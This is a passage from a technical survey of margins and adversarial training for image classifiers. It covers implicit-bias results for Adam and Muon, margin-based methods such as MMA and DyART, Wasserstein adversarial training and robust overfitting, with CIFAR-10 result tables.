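For the 100 orthogonal points, an l2 radius of 5 halves the averaging network's worst score margin, so its squared norm has to double, to 0.57. This is still well below 2, the squared norm that the network without thresholds needs even when there is no adversary. A radius of 30 rules out all the networks that ordinary gradient flow could reach, since their input margins are at most 20.2, but the threshold network still satisfies the constraints after rescaling. As with linear classifiers, only a radius close to the largest possible input margin guarantees a nearly optimal input margin.

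Feng and Paudice cite Lv and Zhu (2022) and Lyu and Zhu (2025) for analyses of the implicit bias of adversarial training beyond the basic linear case. Like the original linear result, these analyses use step sizes exponentially small in the dimension, so they do not show how well the theory describes training with practical step sizes.

Feng and Paudice examined that question through sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. When deterministic gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains a network without an adversary, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it. At this level the steps are too large to follow gradient flow closely. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend. The pattern appeared in four types of network, including a convolutional network and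 a transformer, and under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Small random perturbations of the images did not produce it, so the cause is not simply that the inputs change at every step. These experiments used squared error, which has no exponential tail, so they don't test the convergence to KKT points.

### Adam, Muon and the norm of the weights

Most large networks are trained with methods other than plain gradient descent, and the choice of method changes the norm in the parameter margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study two of them. Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by its recent typical size, so all parameters move by similar amounts. Muon treats each layer's averaged gradient as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. Gronich and Vardi prove that both converge to KKT points of

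$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the l-infinity norm of all the parameters for Adam and the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon.

The proof shows that if the step size decays fast enough, momentum (the averaging of past gradients) eventually makes little difference, because the loss changes slowly enough for the averaged gradient to match the current one in every coordinate that matters. Adam's step approaches the sign of the gradient in those coordinates, and sign descent is steepest descent in the l-infinity norm.

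The theorem assumes that the network is smooth in its weights, which allows a squared ReLU but excludes the ordinary one. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges, with a positive parameter margin, and that Adam runs without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. The result extends to ordinary ReLU networks if each neuron eventually stays either active or inactive on each training point, but this condition appeared to fail in the paper's experiments with ReLU networks.

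In those experiments, two-layer networks had to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. Gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest l2 parameter margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest l-infinity margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. The pattern was the same for the squared and the ordinary ReLU.

Gronich and Vardi leave the effect on adversarial robustness open. These norms measure weights, so an l-infinity parameter margin has no direct connection with l-infinity perturbations of the input. The orthogonal points show that the norm can still affect which solutions training favours. We can compare two networks with 100 ReLU neurons and no biases, one with a separate neuron for each point and one with 50 identical averaging neurons for each class. Under the l2 norm, averaging gives a parameter margin about 7 times as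 large as separate neurons do. Under Adam's norm, the factor is 50, because extra copies of a neuron don't increase the norm. Under Muon's norm, the two margins are equal. The averaging network is less robust, and Adam would favour it most strongly if training followed these margins. But comparing two networks doesn't show which KKT point Adam or Muon would reach.

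## Deep networks trained to push the boundary away from the data

Gradient descent on an ordinary loss favours a large parameter margin, which may leave the input margin small. Training can aim to enlarge the input margin instead, but this requires the distance from each input to the nearest error, which has no formula for deep networks. The networks in this section classify images, mostly from CIFAR-10, and most of the perturbations are l-infinity. The adversary is limited either by a fixed radius for every image or by an average perturbation size across all images.

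### Estimating the distance from a slope

Let $z(\theta,x)$ be the score margin at input $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$. If the score margin kept falling at its present slope, it would reach zero at the distance

$$\hat d=\frac{z(\theta,x)}{\|\nabla_x z(\theta,x)\|_*}.$$

For a linear classifier, the estimate $\hat d$ is the exact distance to the boundary. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in the training loss $\max\{0,\,D-\hat d\}$, where $D$ is a target distance. They also applied the loss to distances in the network's hidden layers.

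The estimated distance to the boundary can be far too small or far too large. If the score is $x^3$ and a positive input lies at 0.1, the score is 0.001 and the slope is 0.03, so the estimate is 0.033, although the boundary at 0 is 0.1 away. If the score is $\tanh(10x)$ and the input lies at 1, the score is almost 1 but the slope is only about $8\times10^{-8}$, so the estimate is about 12 million, although the true distance is 1. Because this estimate exceeds any reasonable target $D$, training would not push the boundary away from the point, however vulnerable it was.

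Differentiating the estimate with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treated the denominator as a constant in each update, and found that this made little difference to accuracy on handwritten digits. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

The shortcut changes what training rewards. For the score $sx+b$ with $s=1$ and $b=0$, and a positive input at $x=1$, increasing $s$ does not move the boundary. But with the denominator held at 1, the estimate appears to grow as fast as when $b$ increases. Part of each update therefore goes into scaling up the scores.

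### The gradient of the true distance

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work with the boundary point itself (MMA stands for max-margin adversarial). Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that brings a correctly classified input $x$ to the boundary, so that the input margin is $d=\|\delta^*\|$. When the weights change slightly, the boundary moves and $\delta^*$ moves with it, but the score margin at $x+\delta^*$ stays at zero. For small changes $d\theta$ and $d\delta^*$, this means that

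$$\nabla_\theta z\cdot d\theta+\nabla_x z\cdot d\delta^*=0,$$

with both gradients taken at $x+\delta^*$. Because $\delta^*$ is the shortest perturbation, sliding its end along the boundary does not change its length to first order. Only movement across the boundary counts, and it changes the length by $-\nabla_x z\cdot d\delta^*/\|\nabla_x z\|_*$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\nabla_\theta d=\frac{\nabla_\theta z(\theta,x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x z(\theta,x+\delta^*)\|_*}.$$

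To enlarge the margin at $x$, training should therefore lower the loss at the boundary point $x+\delta^*$. Ding and colleagues derive this for smooth norms such as l2. The scalar factor in their published formula is missing a minus sign, but their algorithm moves in the right direction. The form above comes from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) and also covers l-infinity.

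We can check the formula on the score $\tanh(10(x+b))$ with $b=0$ and a positive input at 1. Increasing $b$ hardly changes the score at the input. At the boundary point 0, the derivatives with respect to $b$ and $x$ are both 10, so the formula gives a rate of 1, which is correct because the boundary lies at $-b$. The formula gives a rate of zero for scaling up the scores, since a score of zero stays at zero. It needs a non-zero slope at the boundary, so it fails for $x^3$.

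### Points on either side of the training radius

Training with a fixed radius $r$ lowers the loss at the worst perturbed point within $r$, which usually isn't on the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues work out how this affects a single data point, assuming the update lowers that point's worst-case loss.

If a point's margin is larger than $r$, the worst perturbation within $r$ leaves it on the correct side of the boundary. Lowering the loss at the perturbed point keeps the margin above $r$ and pushes away a level set of the score that lies between the original point and the boundary. The distance to that level set is a lower bound on the margin, so training maximises a lower bound. If the margin is smaller than $r$, training pushes away a level set beyond the boundary, whose distance is only an upper bound on the margin.

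For example, suppose the score margin at distance $t$ from a point is $1-t$, so the input margin is 1. With $r=2$, the worst score margin is $-1$. An update that changes the score margin to $0.3-0.5t$ raises its worst value to $-0.7$ but shrinks the input margin to 0.6. With $r=0.5$, an update that raises the worst score margin can also shrink the input margin, for example to 0.83 if the score margin becomes $1.5-1.8t$, but the input margin can't fall below 0.5.

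### MMA training on CIFAR-10

MMA training uses a different distance for each image. For every small batch, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correct image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed ball whenever it leaves it. The radius of the ball is the distance found for that image last time.
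3. Search along the resulting direction, by repeated halving, for the point where the score margin reaches zero.
4. Keep the boundary point if its distance is below the target $D$.
5. Take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, with weight 1 for the misclassified images, 1/3 for the correct ones and 2/3 for the boundary points.

The search replaces the largest wrong output with a smooth approximation that is slightly higher, so it stops a little before the true boundary. The loss includes the correct images because, without them, the scores became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard for the attack to find. Cross-entropy also leaves out the division by $\|\nabla_x z\|_*$. This omission changes only the step length for a single image, but in a batch it changes how much each image counts.

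Ding and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity perturbations. An image counted as robust only if the tested network classified it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, ten generated from random starts on each of the 32 networks in the comparison. TRADES, a 2019 method, adds a penalty for differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 | Radius 24/255 |
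|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Radius growing to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, target 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, target 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

With ten classes, the network trained at a radius of 24/255 does little better than guessing. Increasing the radius from zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images) avoids this failure. This fits the analysis, because margins start near zero, so a large radius exceeds all of them.

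MMA's main benefit in this table is that its target needs little tuning. Raising the target from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising a fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16 points. MMA did not beat TRADES at 8/255.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the l2 margins of 500 training images. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, while some had grown beyond 2.5. After MMA training with a target of 3, 20.4% were below 0.05.

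### Giving vulnerable images more weight

A training step that increases one image's margin can shrink another's. Xu, Sun and colleagues measured how a single step of fixed-radius training at 8/255 changed the margins of the images in the batch. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, which the step was meant to protect, the margin shrank for 28.8% when the step started from an ordinarily trained network and for 29.4% when it started from a partly robust one.

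Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds to the cross-entropy a cost that depends on each correctly classified image's margin $d$:

$$h(d)=\begin{cases}\frac1\alpha e^{-\alpha d} & \text{if } d<D,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It follows the margin gradient derived above, including the division by the slope. It finds boundary points with an attack called FAB, which repeatedly applies the first-order estimate while staying close to the original image. As in MMA, a smooth boundary reduces computation. Each image is weighted by $e^{-\alpha d}$, so images with smaller margins count more.

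The exponential makes only a small difference at the CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha=3$ and $D=16/255$, where an image on the boundary has 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off. Even so, among images less than 4/255 from the ordinarily trained network's boundary, DyART roughly halved the share whose margins were shrinking, from 29.2% to 15.3%.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, for a large CIFAR-10 network. Xu, Sun and colleagues tuned every method for robustness at 8/255.

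| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 85.7% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

In the tests by Ding and colleagues, MMA matched fixed-radius training at 8/255. Here it is nine points behind at 8/255 and no longer has an advantage at 16/255. DyART leads fixed-radius training by only 1.5 points at 8/255. Adding training images from a generative model helped far more than changing the method, and with them DyART reached 63.9% at 8/255 and 93.7% on clean images.

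### Which parts of the method matter

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added parts of DyART to the first-order loss. They used a smaller network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity radius 8/255, and measured distances only to the highest-scoring wrong class. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD that attacks the cross-entropy loss and is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. "Burn-in" means a period of ordinary training before the margin loss starts.

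| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| First-order loss with FAB distances | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
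| With FAB distances and smooth boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

AutoAttack found an error within 8/255 of nearly every test image for the variant whose 49.3% accuracy under APGD-CE makes it look more robust than DyART. Accuracy under one attack can greatly overstate robustness, because the attack may miss the nearest error.

Brooks and colleagues conclude from the APGD-CE results that burn-in and the exponential cost are beneficial. The AutoAttack results don't support this, since both additions left accuracy at practically zero. The jump to 49.3% also coincided with an increase in the margin term's weight from 25 to 1000. At a weight of 25, the exponential cost did slightly worse than burn-in alone.

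They suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates the margin gradient accurately. None of the variants tests this gradient by itself, but the suspicion is plausible because holding the denominator constant rewards larger scores. Large scores can make the cross-entropy gradient too small for an attack like APGD-CE to follow, even when the boundary has hardly moved. DyART's robustness also came with a large drop in clean accuracy here, to 16 points below that of ordinary training.

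### Robustness in another norm

Every result so far tests a network in the norm used to train it. Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in another, but not much. A network that withstands every l-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand l2 perturbations only up to length 8/255, or about 0.031, because a longer one can change a single colour value by more than 8/255. Conversely, for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255.

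Training may give more robustness than these guarantees, but it can also reduce robustness in the other norm, as training against a large l-infinity radius did for the linear classifier on the two-point dataset.

### An average budget for a deep network

A network trained with a fixed radius may also face an adversary that can move some images further than others. Suppose that the root-mean-square distance may not exceed $\rho$. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at image $i$, and let the adversary move that image a distance $t_i$ in the worst direction. For small movements, the average loss rises by the average of $g_i t_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best division of the budget is

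$$t_i=\rho\,\frac{g_i}{G},$$

where $G$ is the root-mean-square of the $g_i$, and the average loss rises by $\rho\,G$. If two images have gradients of size 3 and 1, the adversary moves them by $1.34\rho$ and $0.45\rho$, and the loss rises by $2.24\rho$. Moving both by $\rho$ would raise it by only $2\rho$.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use this rule in an attack that repeats the step 20 times. Cross-entropy would waste part of the budget on images the network already gets wrong, so the attack uses a loss that is constant on those images. For training, they use this attack in TRADES. $G$ depends on all the training images and changes with every update, so they estimate it from a random tenth of the images and give each batch a matching share of the budget.

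They applied this training for up to 20 epochs to five published CIFAR-10 networks, using only the original CIFAR-10 images. The networks were already robust to perturbations within a fixed radius. The table shows accuracy before and after, with l-infinity distances and a limit of 8/255 in both cases. The fixed-radius figures come from 20-step PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Original training data | Fixed radius | Root-mean-square limit |
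|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (TRADES, 2019) | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (2024) | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| With external images (2020) | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Robustness to a fixed radius carries over in part to attacks that can divide the perturbation budget unevenly. Before the extra training, the five networks ranked in the same order under both limits, but each lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy against the uneven attacks. The extra training recovered 1 to 10 of those points. It also improved fixed-radius accuracy for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and reduced it for the other three. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points for all five.

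The true accuracy under the root-mean-square limit is probably lower than these figures. The attack moves each image as a whole, but Le and colleagues found far more errors by splitting an image's probability between destinations. The training also used nearly the same attack as the test, so some of the improvement may not hold against a different attack.

### Margins as predictors of test accuracy

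Statistical learning theory links large margins in support vector machines to accuracy on new data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that deep networks lack this theoretical foundation, so the link has to be tested by experiment.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) studied a public collection of 550 image networks in eight groups. The networks in a group had the same training data but different settings, and all had a training loss near zero. The paper ranked the networks within each group by their average input margin on up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. For most groups, this ranking did not predict test accuracy on clean images. Margins found by a more precise search for the boundary predicted it even less well than first-order estimates.

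Their explanation is that the nearest error often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are always black. An attack can change the predicted label by altering these pixels, but they are black in new digits too.

Mouton and colleagues therefore allowed movement only along the training images' leading principal components, the few directions in which the images vary most. They used three to eight directions, depending on the dataset. This is equivalent to making the perturbation cost infinite in any other direction. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights $(1,10)$ and the data vary only in the first coordinate. The point $(1,0)$ has an l2 margin of 0.0995, but its constrained margin is 1.

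The constrained margins predicted test accuracy better than ordinary input margins, and generally better than hidden-layer margins. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) had used hidden-layer margins for the same purpose, but these need normalising because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes its hidden distances without changing any prediction. A margin can therefore help predict ordinary accuracy when the perturbation cost reflects how the data vary, while the usual lp margin is still the relevant one for an adversary who can change any pixel.

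### Robust overfitting

Robustness on the training images can also keep improving while robustness on new images declines. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found this pattern, called robust overfitting, in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training usually lowers the learning rate, or step size, at set times. After the first reduction, the robust test error fell briefly and then rose for the rest of training. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the error curves, but the error still rose, and its lowest value was higher than with abrupt reductions.

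Stopping training soon after the first reduction avoids most of the damage. The 2020 paper found that early stopping was crucial to the robust test error of 43.4% reported for TRADES. The DyART experiments and those of Brooks and colleagues also used the version of the network that performed best on attacked held-out images. Donhauser and colleagues had found the same benefit in linear classifiers.

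*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) offers an explanation based on the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Training on random batches makes the weights fluctuate, and the paper's bound on the robust test error grows with the product of the curvature and the variance of these fluctuations. Lowering the learning rate reduces the fluctuations in the most curved directions, which at first improves robustness. But the curvature keeps increasing as training continues and eventually outweighs this reduction. Feng and Paudice instead saw the curvature drift downwards after its initial rise, but they trained without random batches.

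An adversary with an average budget doesn't prevent robust overfitting. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the same decline when training over a Wasserstein ball, again shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. They attribute it to sampling error, because the adversary starts from the training images without accounting for how much those images differ from the true distribution.

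Their remedy gives the adversary a second budget, $\tau$. After moving the data to a distribution $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball, the adversary may replace $Q$ with any distribution $Q'$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of $\log(Q/Q')$ under $Q$) is at most $\tau$. This lets the adversary place a share $1-e^{-\tau}$ of the probability, or about 1% when $\tau=0.01$, on any input, however far from the training images. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Liu and colleagues report that their method reduces robust overfitting compared with existing methods, with little extra computation.

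Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data under a fixed radius $r$ is at most the worst-case training loss with Wasserstein budget $r+\sigma$ and second budget $\tau$, for any $\sigma>0$. The required $\tau$ is proportional to the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, divided by the number of training images. They consider this practical because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26.

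That dimension is still too high for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose the images fill a 26-dimensional cube of side 1, with l-infinity distances and a limit on the average distance. Even if $\sigma$ is half the range of a pixel, covering the cube takes $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) balls. With 50,000 training images, $\tau$ would have to exceed 3,700, which allows the adversary to put practically all the probability on the input with the highest loss.
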